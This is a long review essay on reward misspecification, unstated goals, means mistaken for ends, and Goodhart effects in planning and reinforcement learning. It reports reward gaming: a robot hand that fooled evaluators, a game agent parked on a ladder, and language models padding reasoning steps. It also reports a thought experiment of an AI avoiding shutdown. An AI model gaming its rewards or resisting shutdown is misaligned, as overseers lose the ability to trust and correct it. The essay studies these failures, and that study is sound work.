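People sometimes instruct a planner with a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations or actions, and the planner looks for the behaviour with the highest total. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) applies the same account to this case. The designer picks numbers that they think will make the planner produce the outcomes they have in mind.

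The paper calls these outcomes an expectation set. Each expectation bounds how often the robot should be in certain states, with later visits counting for less. "Never enter the flooded room" sets the frequency for that room to zero, and "reach the charging dock" requires a frequency above zero for the dock. The person is content with a reward if every behaviour they think it could produce would meet all their expectations in the world as they picture it. The reward is misspecified if at least one of the behaviours that maximise it in the real world breaks an expectation.

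People could in principle state their expectations directly, but the list might be very long. They would also leave out anything they think can't happen, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward function is right both in the real world and in the world as the supervisor believes it to be. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse. The supervisor would therefore reject any reward that makes the agent press the safe switch. On this view, searching for the person's "true" reward can be a mistake, whereas the goal "end up safe" means the same in both worlds.

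In the example, the agent can't act once it reaches an end state, so it can earn a reward only for pressing a switch. The proof depends on this restriction, because a reward for being in the safe state would work whichever switch leads there. The theorem therefore shows that a mistaken belief can rule out a correct reward, but not that this happens often.

The algorithm for this setting handles two kinds of expectation, states to visit and states to avoid. It starts with the behaviours that would be best for the stated reward if the world worked as the person believes. The person may want the robot to visit any state that all of these behaviours pass through, and to avoid any state that none of them pass through. The planner then looks for a behaviour that meets all of these possible expectations in the real world. If there is none, it asks the person "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need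 to visit this?" about the states that cause the conflict, and searches again using the answers. Each of these searches is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

Suppose the robot's only route crosses a walkway the person doesn't know about. None of the best behaviours in the world as the person understands it uses the walkway, so the planner treats it as possibly forbidden and asks. The planner handles the person's ignorance cautiously, avoiding anything they didn't foresee unless it has no other choice.

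In tests on small grid worlds of 9 to 144 squares, the method asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the type and size of grid. It took under four minutes on the largest grids. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats a stated reward as evidence about the true one, broke an average of about one to six expectations. An older method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within half an hour.

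The comparison with inverse reward design mostly shows how useful it is to ask questions, since that method couldn't ask any. The new algorithm is guaranteed not to violate the person's expectations only if the planner models their beliefs correctly and gets true answers, and both conditions held in the tests.

### How well must the planner know the person?

Both algorithms start with a complete description of what the person believes about the planner. Suppose the tea robot's description is slightly wrong, and the robot assumes the user thinks all the leaves in the kitchen are equally good. "Made from good leaves" then won't be among the facts at the end of the simulation, so the robot never asks about it. The long plan now seems to show that the user cares about the ladder. The robot asks about the ladder, the user says it doesn't matter, and the robot makes tea from the poor leaves because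 it appears to have ruled out every other possibility.

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, replace the single description with a set of possible ones. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, and may be looking forward to both, but doesn't mention either because every route they can think of includes both. The planner sends them by metro instead. Tulli and colleagues therefore treat a place as something the person may want if, in at least one of the possible descriptions, every route passes through it. The planner asks about such places only when it can't include them all.

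On the smallest grids tested, this took an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 when asking about every such place. On the largest, it took about 3 questions instead of nearly 12 in three of the four environments. A program answered the questions, and Tulli and colleagues name user studies as a next step.

A planner could consider every possible version of the person's beliefs, but then almost any place would be unavoidable in some version, and the planner would have to treat nearly everything as a possible goal. The method reduces the number of questions only if the planner already knows roughly what the person believes.

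The same difficulty arises when people judge an AI system's behaviour after the fact. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching on video rewarded the hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. If the system knew what the evaluators believed they had seen, it could credit their approval to grasping. The mathematics assumes an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, which Lang and Forré concede nobody can write down. So far they have only proposed using a looser model that is flexible enough to include the true one, perhaps built from a large AI model.

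### Can language models find the missing goals?

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people normally expect, so it might infer an unstated goal without a formal description of anyone's beliefs. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects a credit card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

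They tested language models on 500 formal planning problems they had generated, rather than on everyday requests like this one. There were 100 problems in each of five standard domains, such as stacking blocks (Blocksworld) and making deliveries (Driverlog). Each problem had two to six goals, and they hid one to five of these from the robot. They also gave the simulated person two to four false beliefs about the starting situation, which made a shorter plan seem possible. The language models had to name all of the person's goals, given the person's plan, the robot's incomplete list of goals, and both the real and the imagined starting situation.

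None of the four models asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about how they would behave in a conversation, since the prompt required a final answer in a set format and nobody was there to reply.

In a second experiment, three of the models first wrote questions. Gemma averaged two per problem, Qwen four and Mistral six. Another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was given the true goals and answered for the person. The models then received the original prompt with the answers added. Sikes and Sreedharan used two wordings of the prompt, and the table shows the percentage of hidden goals each model found before and after it had the answers.

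| Model | Domain | First wording: before → after | Second wording: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Blocksworld | 33 → 66 | 28 → 69 |
| Gemma | Childsnack | 49 → 55 | 46 → 50 |
| Gemma | Driverlog | 37 → 52 | 28 → 53 |
| Gemma | Rovers | 48 → 60 | 46 → 58 |
| Gemma | Satellite | 30 → 37 | 25 → 39 |
| Qwen | Blocksworld | 44 → 47 | 37 → 47 |
| Qwen | Childsnack | 52 → 48 | 46 → 47 |
| Qwen | Driverlog | 66 → 57 | 48 → 56 |
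| Qwen | Rovers | 75 → 70 | 69 → 66 |
| Qwen | Satellite | 55 → 51 | 52 → 53 |
| Mistral | Blocksworld | 33 → 46 | 18 → 44 |

Mistral finished too few problems in the other domains for a useful comparison. The fourth model, Llama, was tested only in the first experiment, where it finished 34 of the 500 problems with the first wording. It found 59% of the hidden goals in the 14 Blocksworld problems it finished.

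The answers helped Gemma in every domain, most of all in Blocksworld, where it found more than twice as many hidden goals. Qwen did better than Gemma without answers but gained little from them, and with the first wording it did worse in four of the five domains. Some of the small differences may be due to which problems the models finished. With the first wording, for example, Gemma completed 92 Satellite problems without answers and 78 with them.

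With answers, the models also named more goals that the person didn't have. Averaged across domains for the first wording, the share of responses with at least one invented goal rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. As a result, Qwen named exactly the right set of goals in only 37% of Rovers problems, down from 52%. But in Blocksworld, Gemma named exactly the right set in 42% of problems, up from 13%. An invented goal can also do harm, because it may rule out plans the person would have liked.

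The prompt's wording also affected the results. The second version told the models explicitly that the robot's goals were only some of the person's, but before they had answers, all three found fewer hidden goals with it than with the first version in every domain in the table. The gap was 18 points for Qwen in Driverlog, larger than any change the answers made to Qwen's results.

These results are fairly weak, given how much information the models had. A short program that simulated the person's plan and listed every fact true at the end would have found all the hidden goals, along with many facts the person didn't care about. But these were mid-sized open models, and stronger ones might do much better. Sikes and Sreedharan plan to test paid models next.

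A larger limitation is that the researchers removed goals at random, as Mechergui and Sreedharan had done in their tests of the tea algorithm. Nobody in either study left out a goal because they thought it was inevitable. The experiments measure how well a planner can recover missing goals, but not whether mistaken beliefs about planners lead people to list fewer goals. That claim still rests on examples and argument.

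### A language model in the person's place

DeepSeek, which simulated the person, often answered a question by listing all the goals. Sikes and Sreedharan acknowledge that this may have partly defeated the purpose of the experiment, since the other model then had nothing left to infer. According to the theory, direct questions fail because real people can't list what they take for granted, but DeepSeek could because it already had the list.

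At other times it misled the questioner by replying that there were no goals beyond those already listed, overlooking that the robot couldn't see the list. This is the kind of mistake the theory attributes to people, but it happened by accident, and nobody measured how often.

Simulated users are usually more helpful than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, served by the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The models tended to give all the relevant details at the start and rarely showed frustration, whereas people revealed less at a time. On an index of resemblance to human behaviour, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7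 when compared with one another. When the researchers prompted one model to act more like a person, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Even that comparison probably understates the problem for research on unstated goals, because the human customers were acting out written instructions and didn't have to work out what they wanted. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), which tests how well language models clarify software requirements, makes the related point that a simulated user is unrealistic even if all its answers match the true requirements, because real users differ in how much they disclose and some change their minds.

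Language models may also be bad at simulating users who are wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how real and simulated users respond when an assistant challenges something they have said. One GPT-based simulator objected mainly when the assistant was factually incorrect, and it corrected the position it was supposed to defend. Another GPT simulator and two based on Claude behaved more like real users, and telling the first simulator to limit its knowledge helped. A simulator that corrects its own character's errors can't show how a planner would handle a user who wrongly believes the robot can climb ladders.

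Sikes and Sreedharan's figures therefore can't show how much asking questions would help with real people. The measured benefit would be too high if a cooperative model recited its goals, and too low if a model gave false answers.

### Stated goals that the person would give up

The work on missing goals also assumes that people want everything they do state. The tea algorithm can add goals to the list but never remove one, and if the robot can't achieve a stated goal, it reports that no plan exists. In the invented diner's case, such a planner might discover the wish for a short journey, but it would never check whether the restaurant had to be rated 3.8.

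It also couldn't record a trade-off, because each fact either belongs to the intended goals or doesn't. A user couldn't say, for example, that they want the good leaves unless fetching them takes an hour. If people form some preferences only when asked, a question such as "Would you mind poor leaves?" may create the goal it was meant to uncover.

Expectation alignment interprets what people state less rigidly. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people often reward both the results they want and the steps they think will help achieve them, so a high reward doesn't prove that a state is a goal. Their algorithm can ask the user about such a state and drop it if it isn't a goal.

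Mistaken beliefs can also lead people to list goals they don't have. The tea drinker might think the robot can reach the good leaves only by ladder, and so ask it to use the ladder and make tea with the good leaves. The robot would then report that no plan achieves both goals, although it could have made the tea the user wanted without the ladder.

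## What happens when a means is stated as if it were the end?

For the tea drinker, using the ladder was only a way to get good tea. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney calls such a goal a means objective, because it matters only if it helps achieve something else, unlike a fundamental objective, which matters in itself. In his oil pipeline example, following safety procedures leads to sound construction, which reduces accidents and so prevents deaths and environmental damage. Only preventing deaths and preventing environmental damage are fundamental objectives. Keeney has people ask why they care about a goal to tell which kind it is.

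People's lists of goals mix means with ends because people ask for what they believe will lead to what they want, and a means is often easier to picture or measure. The diner's "rated at least 3.8" is a means, since the diner cares about the food. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* describes how people who draft air pollution standards usually think in parts per million, although the public may care about health, visibility and jobs. In course slides on wildlife management, McInturff, Cochrane and colleagues warn against confusing an endangered species' survival rate with its long-term persistence. These practitioners' observations don't measure how common the mistake is.

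A planner that treats a means as the end can miss better ways of reaching the real end. *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives* (Quade, 1981) describes an official who asks where to build a medical centre when the real aim is better health services. Neighbourhood clinics or screening programmes might do more, but a planner told to place a medical centre will compare only sites.

A plan can also achieve the stated means without achieving the end. Quade borrows an example about traffic police, who can catch the most speeders by hiding. If the town wants fewer accidents, officers in plain view may work better, even though they make fewer arrests.

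Keeney also warns of double counting. Suppose the diner lists both "a short journey" and "home by nine", but wants a short journey only because it gets them home by nine. A planner that takes off points under both headings will penalize the same minutes twice and give up too much good food to save them.

Planning for a means is still sometimes reasonable. Quade describes a fire department in Wilmington that didn't know how the locations of its fire companies affected deaths and property losses, so its analysts planned for short travel times instead. He cautions that a substitute like this can mislead unless it serves the larger goal in all circumstances. That condition is hard to meet when a planner searches thousands of unfamiliar plans.

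### Reward and value

The harm can be much greater when someone trains an agent to pursue the means repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The choice alone doesn't show whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them but eats them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

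Their mathematics separates two numbers for each state, meaning each situation the agent can be in:

- The reward is how much the person wants the state for its own sake. An agent does well if its average reward per step is high over the long run.
- The value measures the state's prospects. It is the total by which rewards from that state onwards should exceed the best long-run average, if the agent acts as well as possible.

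A dentist's waiting room has a low reward and, for someone with toothache, a high value. A proxy reward conflates the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1 the proxy is simply the value.

### The three-state example

Marklund and colleagues then describe an environment with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal −1 and the terminal goal M, a large positive number. In the first two states the agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

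Suppose ε is 1/50 and M is 20. The agent needs 50 steps on average to leave the common state, then spends one step at each goal. A full cycle takes 52 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.37 per step, which is the best the agent can do.

Suppose the designer rewards the instrumental goal with 1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Under this proxy reward, the full cycle earns 21 in 52 steps, about 0.40 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment. Any proxy reward above about 0.39 for the instrumental goal has the same effect.

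The table shows how much conflation this takes, with the value of the common state set to 0.

| | True reward | Value | Proxy at β = 0.05 | Proxy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.27 | −0.04 | 0.93 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.63 | 19.98 | 19.96 |
| Average per step over the full cycle | 0.37 | | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The highest-scoring behaviour switches abruptly at a β of about 0.07. At β = 0.05, the full cycle still scores higher than staying at the instrumental goal, so the agent behaves perfectly. At β = 0.1, staying scores higher, and the agent does as badly as it can.

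For small ε, the switching point is roughly ε + 1/M. With a terminal goal worth 100 and a wait of 100 steps, a β of about 0.02 is enough to cause the switch. The paper's first theorem shows that in the three-state example, however small the degree of conflation β, the behaviour that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. With M and ε fixed, though, a small enough β does no harm.

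### How people's choices lead to the same confusion

A faulty reward can be learned from people's preferences as well as written by hand. A common method shows people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, asks which they prefer, and fits a reward under which the preferred clips tend to have higher totals. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip, but they also consider what is likely to happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a chess player who cares only about winning, but who will often prefer the clip in which the opponent loses a queen, although nobody has won yet.

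The second theorem of the 2025 paper applies to any environment with a finite number of states. It assumes that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, that each pair shows two single moves from the same state, and that the comparisons link all the states. With unlimited data, the common method then learns a reward that equals the value plus a constant. Both clips start in the same state, so the reward there cancels out, leaving only the difference in value between the two end states. The method treats this as if it were a difference in reward.

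According to the third theorem, a reward learned this way makes the agent stay at the instrumental goal in the three-state example whenever M exceeds a bound, which is about 1.02 for ε = 1/50. The trip to the terminal goal is worth making only if M is above 1, so the agent wrongly stays in almost every case where it should go. With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value instead.

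There is evidence that people do choose in roughly this way. For *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught online workers to play a delivery-van simulation in which coins, roadblocks and the destination had dollar values. The workers then compared pairs of short routes, and the researchers kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood the task. A model that counted only the money earned along the way had a prediction error of 0.62, compared with 0.69 for pure guessing. A model that also counted how good the van's position was at the start and end of a route had an error of 0.57. The advantage is modest, but because the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could separate the two influences. Among pairs with the same difference in money, people tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position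 more.

If choices reflect both reward and value, a learning method can estimate both. Marklund and Van Roy tested this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a small grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered nearly the same reward from each, using roughly 15,000 comparisons. It learned faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same state, because the person's expectations about the future then cancelled out. But the simulated people chose exactly as the method assumed, so the test gives little evidence of how well it would work with real people.

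*RLHS* (2025) asks people for feedback after they have seen simulated consequences, so they rely less on their own predictions. According to its theoretical analysis, this generally reduces misalignment.

### Which environments are vulnerable?

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when there are both high-reward states that the agent can't visit often and high-value states that it can visit often but whose own reward is well below average. The terminal and instrumental goals in their example are states of the first and second kind, respectively.

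Marklund and colleagues' best evidence comes from a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained video game agents on learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. Completing the level ends the game and all further reward, but the agent can stand at the top of the ladder indefinitely, and it did. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate error, a learned reward for nearly catching him.

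Another example is an imagined AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists might ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. A reward learned from therapists' transcripts might credit each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could collect more credit by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning company would notice and fix this, but the AI might then settle on some other intermediate step.

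They also propose an unusual reason why an AI system might avoid being shut down. The familiar argument is that staying on helps with almost any goal. Here, the person's goal is for the system to shut down, and a conflated reward gives credit for steps towards shutdown. The system can keep earning that credit only if it never takes the last step. Like the therapist example, this is a thought experiment.

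A planner that produces a single plan is less exposed to this problem because it can't earn the same credit repeatedly. The diner who asks for a high rating instead of good food may still get a poor dinner. The danger is greater for an agent that works towards someone's goals over months and earns credit for each sign of progress.

### Doesn't rewarding intermediate steps usually help?

Engineers often reward intermediate steps on purpose, because an agent rewarded only at the end may try many things before it learns whether any of them helped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewarding individual steps has worked well for mathematical reasoning, though a model may learn to write steps that sound right but are wrong.

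The safety of such rewards depends largely on whether the agent receives them for making progress or for being in a promising state. In 1999, Ng and colleagues published a way to add rewards for progress without changing the best behaviour. The agent gains points for moving to a more promising state and loses the same number for moving back. In the three-state example, if promise is measured by value, the agent would gain 18.27 on reaching the instrumental goal and another 1.37 on reaching the terminal goal, then lose 19.63 on returning to the common state. Apart from rounding, these cancel out. Staying at the instrumental goal would add nothing to the agent's true reward of −1, so it would move on.

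In a 1998 experiment, a bicycle-riding agent earned a reward for getting closer to its destination but lost no reward for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, make the best case that learning from choices need not go wrong. They argue that the common method learns something closer to an action's advantage, which is how far the action falls short of the best one available. The best action always scores 0 and every other action scores less. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal would score about −1.37 per step, so an agent rewarded this way would leave. In their tests on small grids, agents also learned faster from advantage than from the true reward. But this approach is only guaranteed to work if the advantages are exact. If errors give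 some loop a positive total, the agent never finishes the task, and if every loop has a negative total, it may end a task that it should continue.

Rewards for steps have produced similar failures in language models. In *Stop Summation* (2025), adding up the rewards for all the steps in an answer led a model to write thinking steps without solving the problem. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent partly on a judge's scores for its intermediate steps. Late in training, the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result, so its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Phasing out the step reward partway through training reduced this problem. The resulting agent averaged 0.568 across three types of task, only slightly above the 0.559 of an agent trained on outcomes alone. *Linking Process to Outcome*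 (2025) instead tied each step's reward to the final outcome, which avoided the repetitive text that ordinary step rewards had encouraged.

These failures look like conflation, but none of the three experiments measured how much its step rewards mixed reward with value. The second theorem shows that conflation can arise in any finite environment, given its assumptions about how people choose, but the two theorems on severe misalignment cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a theorem for more complex environments to future work. They also say that a learned reward is unlikely in practice to be the exact blend of reward and value that their definition requires.

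## How much harm can an omitted goal do under strong optimisation?

A planner has no reason to protect a goal that someone leaves off the list, because that goal earns no credit at all, whereas someone who mixes up means and ends when writing a reward still gives the end some credit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of when such an omission leaves people worse off than if they had never used the planner.

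### A world with limited resources

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The person can tell the planner about only J < L of them, because the full list would be too long or some attributes are too hard to measure. The planner's proxy rises with each of these J attributes and does not depend on the others.

Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The planner changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as resources permit. The model makes no other assumptions about how the planner does this.

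The first theorem shows that if the planner settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. If one were above its floor, the planner could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute and raise the proxy. It would therefore not have settled on that state. This holds however much the person values the unmentioned attribute and however little the freed resources add to the proxy.

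Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome may not be bad. The floor may be tolerable, and the person may gain more from the mentioned attributes than they lose on the rest.

### A worked example

Their example is a website that decides which posts to show people. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, because users have limited attention and the page has limited space. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the planner only about revenue and engagement.

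Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimising the incomplete list raises true utility from 16 to 20, the highest value the resources allow. After that, every further gain in the proxy lowers true utility. The last step is the worst, with the proxy gaining 0.14 and true utility losing 1.86. By then, giving up the last point of well-being frees only 1 of the 100 units of resources, while another full point of revenue would take about 15.

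Attributes cannot fall below zero, so once diversity and well-being reach it, true utility stops falling, at 14.14. The size of the loss also depends on how many attributes the designers left out. If the proxy is the plain sum of the attributes they included, full optimisation ends with a true utility of 10 for one attribute, 14.14 for two, 17.32 for three and 20 for all four. In this example, optimisation raises true utility only when the proxy includes at least three attributes.

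Some of these outcomes are worse than others. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theoretical work often compares an agent only with the best possible one, which doesn't show whether the agent did any damage. They compare its performance with two other values. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to the person's wishes, such as one that leaves a random arrangement of blocks where a player had built a city in Minecraft. Performance is η-catastrophic if it has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

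If the website's value would otherwise have stayed at 16, ending at 17.32 is beneficial, though short of the best, and ending at 14.14 is harmful. Suppose a site with none of the four attributes, worth 0, stands in for the orthogonal value. The harmful outcome is then about 12% of the way from 16 to 0, which few people would call a catastrophe.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact condition under which the loss can be made arbitrarily large. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are worth at least u to the person and that the resources allow, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

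If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, full optimisation is guaranteed to end at or below that level if a single unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that the planner could push as high as it will go while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Two small examples show what the condition rules out. In both, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and x and y both start at 0.

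- **The resource limit is x + y ≤ 0.** One unit of y always buys one unit of x. With a floor of −100 under y, the planner ends at x = 100 and y = −100, and true utility is still 0. The omission does no harm, however low the floor. The condition fails here because a person who values both attributes equally is just as happy at any point along the limit.
- **The resource limit is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2.** Lowering y now frees less and less, and x can never rise above 0.69. With a floor of −10, true utility ends at about −9.3. With a floor of −100, it ends at about −99.3, although the extra 90 units of y bought almost no x.

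Harm can therefore be unlimited only if the trades get steadily worse and an unmentioned attribute can become indefinitely bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the worsening trades by diminishing returns or rising costs, both of which are common. Attributes that can fall without limit are rarer. For example, a diner who forgets to mention price can lose no more than the planner can charge to their card.

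The website doesn't fully meet the condition either, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as an example that does. Their theorem requires that lowering an attribute always frees resources. The website's resource use is a sum of squares, so lowering an attribute frees resources only while the attribute is above zero. Because −3 uses as much as 3, a planner would stop lowering it at zero even without a floor.

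### Two remedies

Both remedies keep the compactness condition and add that trades worsen smoothly, with no sudden jumps in utility or cost.

One remedy is for the planner to keep every unmentioned attribute at its current value. If the proxy also weights the mentioned attributes as the person would in the current state, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the example, though, this prevents all improvement. Diversity and well-being, both at 7, together use 98 of the 100 units, and the other 2 are already split between revenue and engagement in the best way, so the site stays at 16 when it could have reached 20.

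The planner would also have to protect attributes that nobody has told it about. Researchers have tried to do this by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect reliable protection to remain difficult.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. The person looks at the current state and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the planner off. This isn't enough by itself, because between two checks a planner could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue. If the person has to prepare for the worst such planner, their best option is to switch it off immediately.

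Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient planner, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only in return for the largest possible gain in the mentioned ones. The person then names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, where one more unit of resources adds the most utility. Together, these conditions guarantee that true utility rises for some distance from the current state.

On the website, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers named the right pair. When all four levels reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, the guarantee no longer holds, and the designers should stop. If they don't check until revenue and engagement are at 7 and diversity and well-being are at 1, the latter two have become the most sensitive, and the designers should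 name those instead.

This only works if the planner changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, and does not interfere with the person's ability to correct it. The person must also be able to tell which attributes matter most at the moment, even though they couldn't list them all. That is fairly plausible, since people often recognise what they want when they see it. The limit on speed is harder to meet with software that can complete hundreds of actions before anyone checks.

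If the assumptions of both remedies hold, combining them is certain to reach the best state, which neither remedy guarantees alone. At each check, the person names one of the most sensitive attributes and one of the least sensitive, and the planner holds the others fixed. Naming revenue and diversity first would take the site from 1, 1, 7, 7 to 5, 1, 5, 7, which is worth 18. Naming engagement and well-being next would take it to 5, 5, 5, 5.

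### A complete list with the wrong weights

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study proxies that leave attributes out, but a proxy can also include every attribute and value them wrongly. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model considers too narrow a range of proxies. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this criticism and studies planners that know everything the person cares about but make trade-offs at the wrong rates.

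Such a planner always ends at a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that the damage depends on the worst such state. If one of these states is worth only η to the person, some proxy with the wrong trade-offs will lead the planner there. In their example, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, the agent could give up satisfaction altogether to serve more meals.

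Wrong weights can do more harm than an omission. Suppose the website's designers name all four attributes but weight ad revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others. The planner ends at about 9.85 for revenue and 0.99 for each of the rest, with a true utility of 12.8, compared with 14.14 when the designers left out diversity and well-being.

Cross and colleagues also consider a planner that values nearly every state correctly. In their example, two trains approach a junction with two switches and so four possible settings. The planner values three of these settings as the railway's staff do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide. As optimisation increases, the collision becomes certain. Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, harmful proxies like this exist however small the share of states the planner may get wrong.

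Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these results show harmful proxies exist but do not show that training is likely to produce them. They describe the proxy in one of their proofs as not particularly natural.

The railway proxy is also accurate only in that its errors are rare. If a proxy is instead never wrong by more than ε in any state, the person loses at most 2ε. This is because the planner's choice scores at least as high on the proxy as the truly best state does, and the proxy can overrate the choice by at most ε and underrate the best state by at most ε. Serious harm therefore requires a large error somewhere, and strong optimisation tends to select states with such errors.

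### Useless or harmful?

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as the goal plus a gap, and assume that the gap is independent of the goal. A planner keeps only the plans with the highest proxy scores. They call the Goodhart effect weak when further selection becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it becomes harmful. They show that which one occurs depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how quickly very large gaps become rare.

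Two of the cases are easy to compare with example numbers. Suppose the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the gap averages 1/60 in both cases. In the thin-tailed case, the gap follows an exponential distribution, so large gaps become rare very quickly. In the heavy-tailed case, it follows a power law with a minimum of 0.01, and the chance that it exceeds x is (0.01/x)^2.5. The table shows the average goal among the plans the planner keeps.

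| Plans kept | Thin-tailed gap | Heavy-tailed gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 1 in 150 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Top 1 in 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Top 1 in 230,000 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Top 1 in 36 million | 0.98 | 0.52 |

With the thin tail, searching harder soon stops helping but never hurts. With the heavy tail, it eventually undoes nearly all the gains from the earlier search, even though the correlation between proxy and goal across all plans is 0.999.

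A plan's score is its goal value plus the gap. To reach a given score, a perfect plan, with a goal value of 1, needs a gap one unit smaller than a worthless plan, with a goal value of 0. With an exponential gap, this advantage makes the perfect plan more likely to reach the score by the same factor, however high the score is. With the power law, that factor shrinks as the score rises. To score 1.1, the perfect plan needs a gap of 0.1 and the worthless one a gap of 1.1, which makes the perfect plan about 400 times as likely to succeed. To score 11, they need gaps of 10 and 11, and the perfect plan is only about 1.3 times as likely to succeed, so the planner is selecting almost entirely for large gaps.

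A heavy tail isn't harmful in itself, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the goal and the gap both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top plans approaches 1. Exceptional scores then come mostly from plans that serve the goal exceptionally well, and more search makes the proxy more reliable.

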